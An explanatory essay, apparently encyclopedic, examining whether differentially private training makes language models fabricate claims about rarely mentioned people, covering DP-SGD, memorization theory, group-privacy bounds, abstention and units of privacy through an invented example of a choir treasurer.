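# Must privacy-preserving training make language models fabricate claims about real people?

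## What does the question mean, and why does it arise?

Privacy-preserving training builds machine-learning models that reveal little about any single record in their training data. The best-known methods use differential privacy (DP), a mathematical guarantee that researchers first devised for databases of personal records, such as hospital admissions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, learn from text that mentions many real people, most of them only rarely. A model that can learn next to nothing from any one record can learn next to nothing about a person who appears in only one. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that privately trained models produce more false statements than comparable models trained without DP, which raises the question of whether this is unavoidable.

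In an invented example, Henrike Osterwold, a retired piano teacher, appears on only one web page, a village choir's site that lists her as its treasurer. The page is in a model's training data, and a user asks the model who she is. The reply may be correct (she is the choir's treasurer), false (for instance, she is a lawyer convicted of fraud), or vague ("she seems to be active in her local community"). The model may also abstain, which means that it declines to answer or states that it does not know.

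Only the false reply is a fabricated claim, meaning a specific false statement that the model produces without support in its data. If the choir's own page had her role wrong, a model that repeated the mistake would not be fabricating. Ramesh and colleagues define hallucination more broadly, as any claim without support in the training data, even one that happens to be true. But they also insist that failing to learn a fact is different from hallucinating. A model that never learned the choir page could output nothing about Osterwold, or something generic, without leaving anyone worse off.

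A correct reply can also harm the person it describes. Sherman (2026), writing for the US privacy organisation EPIC, describes a test in which the technology site Futurism gave the chatbot Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok reportedly returned correct, current home addresses for at least ten of them. Those addresses could have come from several places, so the test is a fair illustration of the harm but poor evidence about memorization.

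Training a model to give vague answers can still lead to false claims. *ReLearn* (2025), a paper on making models forget chosen data, includes a template for generating replacement answers that stay on topic but leave out names, dates and places. The paper also calls for replacing sensitive details with "unrelated but conceptually relevant information". If that substitute is specific enough, the answer is false rather than vague.

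### How a model comes to repeat personal data

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) describe the usual training objective in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. The model receives the beginning of a text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that came next. On the choir's page, this means raising the probability of "treasurer" after Osterwold's name. Carlini and colleagues point out that the ideal solution to this task is to memorize what follows every opening in the training set. To write new text, the model draws a token from its probabilities, appends it and repeats.

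That procedure treats a fact about a private person the same way as a fact about chemistry, and the training data is full of facts about private people. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of a large collection of images and text scraped from the web, found personal information in it. Outsiders can sometimes extract such data by querying the trained model. Carlini and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from OpenAI's GPT-2, although each appeared in just one training document. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports recovering personal information about dozens of people from ChatGPT.

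### What differential privacy guarantees

NIST, the US standards agency, describes differential privacy as a technology that quantifies the risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, give the formal version. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if one is a copy of the other with a single record added or removed. A randomized training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbours and any set S of possible outputs,

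Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A outputs the whole trained model, and the probabilities come from random noise in training. Since D and D′ can swap places, the limit holds in both directions.

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means more privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) presents a Google language model of the same name, with one billion parameters, trained from scratch at ε ≤ 2. At ε = 2, one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e², or about 7.4, leaving δ aside. Suppose a model trained without the choir page would name Osterwold as treasurer once in 10,000 attempts, counting the chance in training as well as in answering. With the page included, it would do so at most about 7.4 times in 10,000. The baseline answer is what the model would say if trained without her records, and a small ε keeps the actual answer close to it.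 With ε = 0, the model could learn nothing from any data. Ponomareva and colleagues give 10 as the usual upper limit for ε in deep learning. At that limit the factor is about 22,000, so the formula would rule out nothing in this example.

The second number, δ, allows for a small failure of that bound. In the worst case that Ponomareva and colleagues consider, each record has a probability δ of triggering an output that reveals its presence. The expected number of exposures among n records is then δ × n, so they recommend a δ far below 1/n. With the common algorithms, failures are less severe in practice because a looser bound still holds where the bound for ε fails.

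How much protection a person gets depends on what counts as one record, which is called the unit of privacy. It can be a training example, a document, or all the data from one user. For VaultGemma it is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna write that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but that it can generally supply a fact that appears in many sequences. Osterwold's one page could easily fit in one sequence. Someone with forty pages gets much weaker protection at the same ε. Researchers disagree about which unit suits ordinary text.

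Post-processing, which means anything done to a DP model without using the private data again, cannot weaken its privacy guarantee. An attacker can question the model for years and still learn no more than the bound allows. A developer can filter the model's replies, or train it on public examples of saying "I don't know", without reducing privacy. But post-processing cannot extract facts about the choir that the model never learned.

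### One step of DP-SGD

Developers normally train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent. They take a random batch of examples, compute how to adjust the parameters to predict those examples better, make a small adjustment, and repeat this many thousands of times. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues modified this procedure into DP-SGD, now the standard private training algorithm, in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) still presents it in essentially the same form.

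For each example i in the batch, the algorithm computes a separate gradient gᵢ. This is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, giving the direction in which the model's error on that example grows fastest. Ordinary training would simply average the gradients. DP-SGD first clips each of them to a maximum length C:

ḡᵢ = gᵢ × min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖)

A gradient shorter than C stays as it is. A longer one keeps its direction and shrinks to length C, so with C = 1 a gradient of length 8 loses seven eighths of its force. The algorithm then sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise z with a standard deviation of σC in every coordinate, and divides by the number of examples in the batch, |B|:

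g̃ = (Σ ḡᵢ + z) / |B|

Last comes the update. The parameters θ move a short way against this noisy average, with a learning rate η setting the length of the move:

θ(new) = θ − η × g̃

Clipping limits how much Osterwold's choir page can change the model, and the noise hides whether the page contributed at all. The model can still learn widely repeated facts because the contributions of many pages add up. Along any one direction, the noise has a typical size of σC, while a single page contributes at most C. If σ is 1, Osterwold's page contributes no more than the typical size of the noise. Five hundred pages in the same batch that all contribute in the same direction can add up to 500C, while the noise stays the same size.

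Each training step loses some privacy, and a procedure called a privacy accountant adds up the loss. The 2016 paper was important partly because it introduced a tighter way to calculate this total. With batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues could certify an ε of about 1.26, where the best earlier theorem gave about 9.34. The training run is the same in both cases, and the lower ε comes entirely from a better proof.

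### The argument, and what "must" could mean

The case for thinking that privacy leads to fabrication has four premises:

1. Most people appear in very few training records.
2. A model can be accurate about rare cases only if it memorizes them.
3. Private training prevents memorization.
4. A model that lacks a fact will invent one when someone asks.

If all four hold, a privately trained model will fabricate claims about most of the people users ask about, but some of the four are better supported than others.

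It seems safe to assume that most people appear rarely in training data. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of resources for studying how models acquire knowledge, groups the entities in a training corpus of 3.6 billion tokens by how many hyperlinks each has. Of the roughly 4.3 million entities in these groups, about three quarters have ten links or fewer, and only 13,000 have more than a thousand. The groups include entities of every kind, not just people, but a choir treasurer would presumably rank near the bottom.

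Memorization, in the second premise, means that a model gets an example right because that example was in its training data, and would probably have got it wrong otherwise. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman has defined this formally. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) reports that models answer a question more accurately when more training documents mention both its subject and its answer. People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest such documents, so the rare questions were not harder in themselves. The link between frequency and accuracy is a correlation, and it leaves open whether a model could be right about rare cases by some means other than memorization.

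DP limits memorization of a single record by definition, but how well it protects a real person in practice is less clear. Sinha and McKenna prompted VaultGemma with the first 50 tokens of training passages and detected no memorized continuations. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, argue that this test probably missed the sequences most likely to be memorized. Protection also depends on more than ε. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b on profiles of fictional authors, using different training settings with the same guarantee of ε = 8. Some of the resulting models gave the right genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others had learned hardly any. The researchers had enlarged the dataset fourfold with paraphrases, so a fact about one author could appear in several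 records, while the guarantee covered each record individually.

The step from ignorance to invention is the most open to doubt, because it depends on what a model does when it hasn't learned something. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, tested what eight ordinary, non-private models output about named people. For everyday EU residents, GPT-4o reached at least 60% accuracy on 11 of 50 attributes, including gender, hair colour and languages, several of which anyone might guess from a name. In their tests on famous and invented names, many models defaulted to stock answers with high measured confidence, such as "ambidextrous" for handedness or "+1" for a phone number. However, the instructions told the models to complete a fragment and output nothing else, which left no room to abstain. The study is therefore good evidence of what models output when they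 have to answer, but much weaker evidence of what a chatbot would say when it doesn't have to.

How reliably a model can abstain when it lacks information depends partly on its calibration, the agreement between its confidence and how often it is right. *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a confidence of 0.1 to each of a set of cases. If the classifier is calibrated, it is right about 10% of them. A calibrated model that never learned about the choir would give a low probability to every particular occupation for Osterwold. Picking one at random would usually produce a false claim, which the model could avoid with a rule to answer "I don't know" when its confidence is low.

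The word "must" can have three senses here. In the mathematical sense, the claim is that no system could satisfy differential privacy (DP) and also avoid fabricated claims, so a single counterexample would disprove it. Ramesh and colleagues do not believe this claim; they write that the definition of DP does not inherently imply more hallucinations. A weaker claim is that current methods, especially DP-SGD, regularly raise the rate of false statements in the models people build in practice. Only measurement can settle that claim, and it could be true even if the mathematical one is false.

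On the weakest reading, fabrication is a risk of private training unless developers take steps to prevent it, for example by training the model to abstain. This reading makes developers responsible, so they could not excuse a model's defamatory claims by saying that privacy law made them unavoidable. Ramesh and colleagues did not test remedies like abstention training, but they expect them to reduce the problem without eliminating it, because nobody has fully cured hallucination in models trained without differential privacy either.

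## Does accuracy about rarely mentioned people require memorization?

If one page about Paris vanished from the training data, a model would still name the capital of France correctly, because thousands of other pages contain the same fact. The argument's second premise is that rare cases are different, so that a model can be right about Henrike Osterwold only by memorizing the choir's page. The main theoretical support for this premise comes from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019), which tried to explain why ordinary, non-private neural networks often fit 95–100% of their training examples, including mislabelled ones, while getting only 50–80% of new examples right. Feldman argued that an algorithm has to fit its training data this closely to perform well on rare cases, although textbook theory treats such close fitting as a fault.

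### Feldman's theorem

In Feldman's basic model, the world contains N items, each with one correct label. Some items are common and many are rare, but the learning algorithm starts with no information about which are which. It receives n labelled samples and must then label new samples drawn with the same frequencies. In a more realistic version, each item stands for a subpopulation, such as photographs of one bird species in flight.

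Feldman defines how far an algorithm A memorizes the label yᵢ of example xᵢ in a dataset S as a difference between two probabilities:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S without example i]

Here h is the trained model, and the probabilities come from randomness in training. Suppose a model names Osterwold's role correctly in 90% of training runs that include the choir's page, and in 2% of runs that leave it out. The memorization score is then 0.88. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

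Moving one term across the equation shows that accuracy with the example equals accuracy without it plus the memorization score. For a fact that nothing else in the data hints at, accuracy and memorization are therefore almost the same number by definition. What needed proof was that such cases matter for accuracy overall. Feldman's theorem puts a price on them:

err(A) ≥ opt + τ₁ × E[number of singletons that A gets wrong]

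The term err(A) is the algorithm's expected error on new items, and opt is the lowest expected error that any algorithm could reach with the same amount of data. A singleton is an item that appears exactly once in the training data. Each one that the algorithm fails to fit adds τ₁ to the error, where

τ₁ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

and α is the frequency of an item picked at random. The expression α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance that an item of frequency α appears exactly once in n samples. The formula therefore gives the average frequency of an item, given that it appeared once. That is also the chance that the next question will be about it.

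### Why one example is not enough to judge by

An algorithm can't save much memorization by fitting only the singletons that are likely to come up again, because it can't tell which ones those are. In one of Feldman's examples, 500 items each make up a thousandth of the data, and 500,000 items each make up a millionth. A sample of n = 1,000 will contain about 184 of the more common items exactly once, along with about 500 of the very rare ones. Memorizing the 184 is worthwhile and memorizing the 500 is almost useless, but the algorithm has a single example of each, and nothing in the data separates them. Any given singleton has about a 27% chance of being one of the more common items, so τ₁ is about 0.27/1,000.

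An algorithm with access to the true frequencies could ignore the outliers and lose at most a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Feldman calculates that when there are only two possible labels and no pattern in them, an algorithm that lacks the frequencies and fits only half the data is more than 13 points less accurate than the best possible. Osterwold's single page likewise gives no sign of whether anyone will ever ask about her.

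The result depends on there being enough items with a frequency near 1/n. Feldman also proves that if the data contained only very common and extremely rare items, ignoring those that appear only once would barely reduce accuracy. The result still holds when some labels are wrong. As long as an item's one observed label is more likely to be right than any alternative, the best strategy is to fit it, even though this means fitting some mistakes. A model tuned for accuracy would therefore repeat an error on the choir's page.

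### The Zipf example

Feldman's main numerical example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern. With 50,000 items and 50,000 samples, the most common item makes up about 9% of the data, and an item ranked around 4,400th should appear about once.

About 17% of the samples, or roughly 8,500, are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. Multiplying the number of singletons by τ₁ gives 0.08, so about 8% of new questions will concern an item that appeared once in training. With ten equally likely labels, an algorithm that ignores the singletons still guesses a tenth of them correctly, so it loses about 7 points of accuracy. The best achievable error is about 15%, all of it on items that never appeared in the sample, so the error rises from 15% to 22%. With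 two labels, the best achievable error is 8.5%, and ignoring the singletons adds 4 points because half the guesses are correct.

These losses are uneven across groups. Feldman also works out a case with 60,000 examples, five sixths from one group and one sixth from another. Each group has 5,000 subpopulations, and there are ten labels. Capping every memorization score at 0.5 lowers accuracy by 1.5 points for the larger group and 3.5 points for the smaller one. A differentially private algorithm with ε of about 1.8 would lower accuracy by the same amounts.

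### From labels to facts about people

A date of birth fits the model very well because it can't be inferred from other facts. A guess at the day and month will be right about once in 365 tries. Under Feldman's definition, a language model's accuracy on a birthday it has seen once can exceed that rate only by the amount of memorization. Feldman proves that differential privacy limits correct answers by the same factor e^ε, which here multiplies the 1-in-365 chance of guessing correctly. At ε = 2, ignoring δ, a private model would get the birthday right at most about 2% of the time. Phone numbers and street addresses are even harder to guess.

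A model needs less memorization to get a fact right when it can guess that fact from the question. For example, it can guess gender or native language from a person's name, or occupation if the question mentions their employer. Accuracy on these facts shows little about memorization, and private training should reduce that accuracy less.

Fitting a page and answering a question are also less closely linked for language models than for Feldman's classifiers. The version of the theorem for realistic data assumes what Feldman calls coupling, meaning that an algorithm's prediction on a training example tends to carry over to the rest of that example's subpopulation. The weaker the coupling, the less accuracy the algorithm loses by failing to fit an example. An algorithm that copies the label of the nearest training example has perfect coupling if the subpopulations are well separated. A language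 model might complete the choir page's sentence word for word and still fail when someone asks who looks after the choir's money, in which case it would have memorized private data without gaining any useful accuracy.

The 7-point figure probably doesn't transfer to chatbots. Feldman assumes that questions arrive with the same frequencies as training examples, but people look up neighbours, job applicants and themselves regardless of how many web pages mention them. The figure for chatbots could be higher or lower. The average matters little to Osterwold, though, because the relation between accuracy and memorization holds for her page however often people ask about her.

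### When irrelevant details must be memorized too

Feldman's theorem concerns only the memorization of labels. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks in which any algorithm close to the best achievable accuracy must store nearly everything about many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task.

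In one of these tasks, every example is a string of d bits from a cluster. Each cluster fixes a small share of the positions, and the remaining bits are random. With several examples from a cluster, an algorithm could identify the positions that always agree and discard the others. It can't determine which bits matter from a single example, so it has to keep nearly all of them to recognize another member of the cluster. Across n training examples, the model must store on the order of n × d bits about its data, a constant fraction of everything it received.

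The second task is a simplified form of language modelling. Each subpopulation has its own random string. An example shows the beginning of that string up to a random point, and the algorithm must predict the next bit. Since a test example can stop at any point, the algorithm may have to predict any part of the string. Brown and colleagues' formula for the noiseless version implies that an algorithm within one percentage point of the best achievable error must retain about 86% of a long string that it saw once. They also trained simple classifiers on artificial data from the cluster task and attacked them using only queries. On average, the attacks recovered more than 97% of the bits in the singletons.

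This result is more worrying for personal data than Feldman's, because the choir's page may list Osterwold's phone number next to her role. It also rests on stronger assumptions. One is that the subpopulations are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for natural language. A real language model learns from millions of other pages which kinds of detail tend to matter, and could perhaps discard some of the rest. They expect weaker versions of their theorems to hold without independence, but they haven't proved them. Another assumption is that the amount of data matches the difficulty of the task. If there are as many samples as equally common subpopulations, about 37% of the samples are singletons, but with enough additional data the singletons disappear, and so does the need to store them.

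### Measurements on images

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested whether real networks behave as the theory predicts by measuring memorization in image classifiers. Removing one image at a time and retraining would have taken millions of training runs, so they trained thousands of models on random 70% subsets of the data. For each image, they compared the models trained with it to those trained without it.

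On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The difference is fairly small, but it counts against the intuition that memorized examples are mostly junk.

The better evidence comes from pairs of training and test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for memorized training images that each raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. In ImageNet, they found 1,641 such pairs involving 1,462 test images (2.92% of the test set), of which 1,298 depended on just one training image. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the pairs involved 888 test images (8.88%). When they retrained without the training images in those pairs, accuracy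 on the 888 test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. That accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy, from 76.06% to 73.52%. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples of each, had only 35 pairs.

Some of these effects are artefacts of how the datasets were assembled. The pairs with the strongest influence were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, but more than 80% of the pairs had weaker influence. Without the helpful training image, the CIFAR-100 models still classified 45% of the affected test images correctly, presumably because other photographs share some of the same features. Nothing else in a training set would help a model predict Osterwold's date of birth, so accuracy on biographical facts should depend more on single examples, but Feldman and Zhang did not test text.

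### Theory since 2025

Brown and colleagues' theorems count only examples that appear once. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) extend the analysis to clusters with several examples. They measure memorization as the information a model holds about its training data beyond what it has learned about the underlying pattern. With one d-dimensional example from a cluster, an accurate algorithm must memorize on the order of d bits. With n examples, the requirement falls to roughly d/n bits in their main setting, and simple algorithms come close to that limit. In Brown and colleagues' cluster task, it falls much faster, by a factor of about four with each additional example. Feldman and colleagues conclude that, in their main setting, more data is the only way to reduce memorization without losing accuracy.

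They connect this to language models by noting that predicting the next token is a form of classification, and that models represent similar contexts as nearby points, which form clusters. The connection is informal, but it suggests where the second premise stops applying. If a birthday appeared on forty pages, the memorization score for each page would be low. A model has to trade accuracy against privacy only for people with very few mentions, and how many mentions a private model needs has to be measured.

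Other recent work strengthens the case that memorization is useful. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) shows that, in a simplified linear model, memorizing rare features can help an algorithm handle new combinations of them. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, analyse DP-SGD for small two-layer networks. In their analysis, clipping and noise mainly suppress the incidental patterns that help a network recognize unusual members of a class, rather than the main signal of the class. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the non-private models did about equally well on typical and unusual images, while the private ones did markedly worse on the unusual ones. The experiments are more convincing than the theory, because the theorem compares upper limits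 on the two error rates, and a higher limit doesn't guarantee a higher error.

By contrast, *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) uses random projection and lossy compression to show that memorization is unnecessary in some stochastic convex optimization problems where earlier researchers had argued it was necessary. In convex problems, the error surface is bowl-shaped, with no misleading low points. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, sharpen a theorem from the 2025 paper. By that theorem, if a model carries little information about which samples it was trained on, an attacker who correctly flags many training samples will also wrongly flag nearly as many fresh ones.

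These findings show that learning doesn't always require memorization, but they don't help much with isolated facts, since a date of birth doesn't follow from any wider pattern that a better algorithm could exploit. More broadly, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) considers it unclear how far the settings studied by Feldman and by Brown and colleagues carry over to typical datasets.

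### What happens when the model may abstain

The second premise is sound for facts that a model can't infer, because a model that answers from its own parameters has to memorize what it saw only once. But that doesn't show that a model that hasn't memorized a fact will make a false claim about it. In Feldman's setting, the trained model must label every item and can't answer "I don't know", and any label other than the correct one counts as an error. Brown and colleagues likewise count only misclassifications, and the networks that Zhang and colleagues study always output the class with the highest score.

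This rule makes a large difference in the Zipf example, where items that never appeared in training account for about 17% of new questions and singletons for about 8%. The first two rows below follow from Feldman's figures. The other two apply the same figures to an algorithm that abstains whenever it hasn't learned the item.

| Algorithm | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizes singletons, must answer | 85% | 15% | 0% |
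| Ignores singletons, must answer | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Memorizes singletons, may abstain | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Ignores singletons, may abstain | 75% | 0% | 25% |

Without memorization, the algorithm gives fewer correct answers under either rule, but it gives more wrong answers only when it has to guess. The algorithm that ignores singletons but may abstain makes no false statements, while the one that memorizes everything but must answer is wrong 15% of the time. In this example, permission to abstain prevents more false statements than memorization does.

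The zeros in the table depend on the algorithm being able to recognize which items it has learned. In Feldman's simple setting, a rough count of how often each item appeared would be enough for this. A language model keeps no such count, and it may give a confident answer about someone who barely appeared in its training data. A separate theorem by the computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala links singletons to fabricated claims, but it adds the assumption that the model is calibrated.

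In Feldman's framework, vague answers require less memorization because they are easier to guess. A model trained without Osterwold's record has almost no chance of naming her birthday, but it can infer from her retirement that she was probably born in the twentieth century.

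## How much can a privately trained model know about one person?

Suppose the choir's page congratulates Henrike Osterwold on her birthday and gives the date. DP limits how often a model trained on that page can name the date correctly. A property called group privacy extends the limit to cases where several pages give the date. The calculations below are illustrations and do not describe any real model.

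### A ceiling on correct answers

Take a training set in which k records contain Osterwold's birthday, and remove those records one at a time. Each removal produces a neighbouring dataset, so it can lower the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε. After k removals,

Pr[correct, with the k records] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[correct, without them]

This leaves out δ, whose contribution also grows with k. With ε = 2 and a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰, as in VaultGemma, δ still adds less than one in a hundred million for three records. The bound applies to a model's answers as well as its parameters, because answering a question is post-processing.

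The 2% limit on correct birthdays at ε = 2 assumed a single record and a blind guess that is right 0.27% of the time. With two records the limit rises to 15%, and with three the formula gives 110%, so it no longer sets a limit. At ε = 8 the formula exceeds 100% even with one record, since e⁸ is almost 3,000. For birthdays, the formula is useful only while the number of records times ε stays below about 5.9, the natural logarithm of 365, which means at most eleven records at ε = 0.5 and five at ε = 1.

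Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, prove the one-record version for an attacker who has the model's parameters and every training record except the target. The attacker's chance of reconstructing that record is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing it blind. They also cite an older bound, which never exceeds 100%, for the variant of DP in which neighbouring datasets differ in the contents of one record. With 365 equally likely dates, this bound is 53% for three records at ε = 2 and 89% for one record at ε = 8. A model could stay within those limits and still be right about Osterwold's birthday most of the time.

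The same ε gives much better protection to facts that are harder to guess. If a phone number has seven unknown digits, a blind guess has a one in ten million chance of being right. At ε = 8, training on one record containing the number raises that chance to at most 0.03%, but with two records the limit is 89%. Similarly, in Balle and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, DP-SGD defeated their best reconstruction attacks at values of ε far too large to hide whether an image was in the training set.

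The ceiling also depends on the starting guess. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) points out that such ceilings start from the odds of guessing the easiest value, which may be far from the odds of a real attempt. For Osterwold, the starting point is how often the model would give her actual birthday without having seen it. Suppose a model answers "1 January" 3% of the time because many web forms use that date as a default. For someone with that birthday, the ceiling at ε = 2 is 22%.

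These percentages are averages over the random noise in training. A 2% ceiling could mean that every possible model names the date in 2% of its answers, or that one training run in fifty produces a model that always names it. A developer usually releases only one model, and ε doesn't show which kind it is.

### A floor under false answers

Because the two datasets in the definition can swap places, DP also limits how much a record can reduce the probability of an answer. If the model would make a particular false claim with probability q without Osterwold's record, then

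Pr[false claim, with the record] ≥ e^(−ε) × (q − δ)

Suppose a model trained without the choir's page would call her a lawyer 60% of the time, perhaps because a lawyer has a similar name. Adding the page, which correctly describes her as a retired piano teacher, can't bring that rate below 8% at ε = 2, or below 36% under the stricter privacy of ε = 0.5. More records lower this minimum, to about 1% with two accurate pages at ε = 2.

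This is the closest the definition of differential privacy comes to requiring fabrication. If a model's baseline answer is false, a strict guarantee prevents one true record from fully correcting it. But this conclusion depends entirely on the 60% figure, which is an assumption.

Suppose instead that the model would abstain 99% of the time without the page. Including the page can raise the combined probability of all other answers from 1% to at most 7.4% at ε = 2. The model must therefore still abstain at least 92.6% of the time, and it can make false claims about Osterwold at most 7.4% of the time. If it would never make false claims about her without the page, including the page can raise their probability to at most δ.

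| What the model does without her record | With one record, ε = 0.5 | With one record, ε = 2 | With one record, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right birthday 0.27% of the time | at most 0.45% | at most 2% | no useful limit |
| Makes a particular false claim 60% of the time | at least 36% | at least 8% | at least 0.02% |
| Abstains 99% of the time | at least 98% | at least 93% | at least 0.03% |

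A strict DP guarantee therefore keeps the model close to its baseline answer, whether that answer is a guess or an abstention. The baseline answer may be correct, since a model could infer that a retired piano teacher reads music without having seen Osterwold's page. DP does not limit inferences that don't depend on her record.

A system that refuses every question about a named person would give the same reply with or without any record, so its answers to those questions would satisfy DP at every ε. It would also make no false claims about anyone. This disproves the strictest reading of the question, that no system can be both private and free of fabrication, but the system couldn't help someone find out who looks after the choir's money. Developers would have to teach a more useful system when to abstain and when to answer.

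### Why ε doesn't measure what a model has learned

The bounds show what a guarantee permits, which can be very different from what a model has learned. At ε = 8, some of Hu and colleagues' models had learned most of the fictional authors' genres and others hardly any, and both are consistent with the guarantee. An author's genre appeared, on average, in between three and four of the original records about that author, and fourfold paraphrasing raised this to about fifteen. With k = 15 and ε = 8, kε is 120, which makes the ceiling too high to be meaningful.

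The differences came from ordinary training settings. Raising the learning rate increased how much the models leaked more than raising the number of steps or the batch size by the same proportion did. The usual advice for getting a more capable model out of DP-SGD is to increase all three, so a developer who follows it may also get a model that leaks more at the same official ε.

The official ε is only an upper limit on privacy loss, so Hu and colleagues considered whether differences in the models' real loss might explain why some revealed more than others. They ran a current auditing method, which estimates the loss by comparing how a model treats planted examples that it did and didn't train on. The estimates had almost no relationship to how much the models revealed (a rank correlation of −0.13). The audit may be too weak, or the explanation may be wrong, and the experiment can't distinguish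 between these possibilities.

They conclude that ε can't serve as a certificate of privacy. A regulator could test one model at ε = 8 and find it acceptable, yet another developer's model at ε = 4 could reveal more. For the same reason, a user can't tell from ε whether a model has learned enough about someone to answer correctly.

### Whose record is it?

The number of records that contain a fact, k, depends on the unit of privacy. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma's developers split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. A long profile of a politician therefore counts as several records, while the choir's page may share a single record with unrelated pages.

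Real text can repeat one person's details hundreds of times. Hu and colleagues also trained models on emails from the energy company Enron. They removed duplicate emails and kept about 33,500 for training, but one employee's contact details still appeared in 925 of them, presumably as a signature. A privacy guarantee that covers each email separately gives those details essentially no protection.

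An obvious remedy is to enlarge the privacy unit. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) argues that protecting single examples is not enough for language, because one user may contribute many thousands of them, so its guarantee covers all of a user's data. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) compares two ways of providing this guarantee. A developer can cap each user at k records and use group privacy to convert a guarantee for single records into one for the user, or can average each user's gradients and treat the average as one example in DP-SGD.

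Both methods protect authors, and Osterwold didn't write the choir's page. A guarantee for each author would cover all twelve pages that mention her together if one volunteer wrote them. If twelve people wrote one page each, k would be 12 for her under the same guarantee, just as it would be under a guarantee for each document.

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, make this their main objection to using DP for text. In their example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob discusses it with Charlie. Deleting Alice's messages leaves the news in Bob's replies, and deleting their whole conversation still leaves it in Bob's messages to Charlie. They also found an Enron email in which an employee shared his wife's social security number to set up insurance. She didn't work at Enron, so a guarantee for each author would protect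 her number only as part of her husband's data.

Brown, Lee and colleagues also argue that information does not become less private as more people repeat it, and that no number of people sharing a secret makes it safe to reveal. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial records from offshore companies, for over a year before publishing anything. At ε = 2 for each person, group privacy would give a secret shared by 300 people a combined ε of 600. The ideal unit of protection would be the secret itself, but a developer would then have to find every passage that refers to it, and DP is attractive largely because it avoids such judgements.

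The DP guarantee still holds. It protects a person as well as removing one record would, which may be almost complete protection for a search history, since only one person writes it. Brown, Lee and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that its authors meant for the public. That rule would have kept the Enron emails out but wouldn't do much to prevent fabricated claims. The choir put its page on the web for anyone to read, and a model trained on it might still get Osterwold wrong.

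### The cost of protecting everyone in a document

*It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) proposes a unit of privacy protection that comes closer to a whole person. In its example, Alice writes an email hoping that Bob's recovery from surgery is going well. A guarantee for Alice as the sender doesn't protect Bob, so the paper assigns each email to its sender and all its recipients. The trained model must then behave almost the same if someone replaces the text of every email in the training data that Bob sent or received.

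To provide this, they select a subset of the data in which each person appears at most k times, then run DP-SGD on it with enough noise to cover k records. Finding the largest such subset is computationally hard, but a simple greedy method came within about 1.3% of the best solution in the cases they could check. The larger drawback is how much data they must discard. In a test on 1.7 million abstracts of scientific papers, with each abstract assigned to all of its authors, a limit of two papers per author left about 370,000 abstracts, or 22%. A limit of three left 28%.

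The selection also favours papers with few authors, because each such paper uses up fewer people's allowances. This bias raised the model's error, relative to training on a random sample of the same size, by about as much as dividing ε by 1.4 would. On the web, the same method would tend to discard pages that name many people, such as membership lists and local news.

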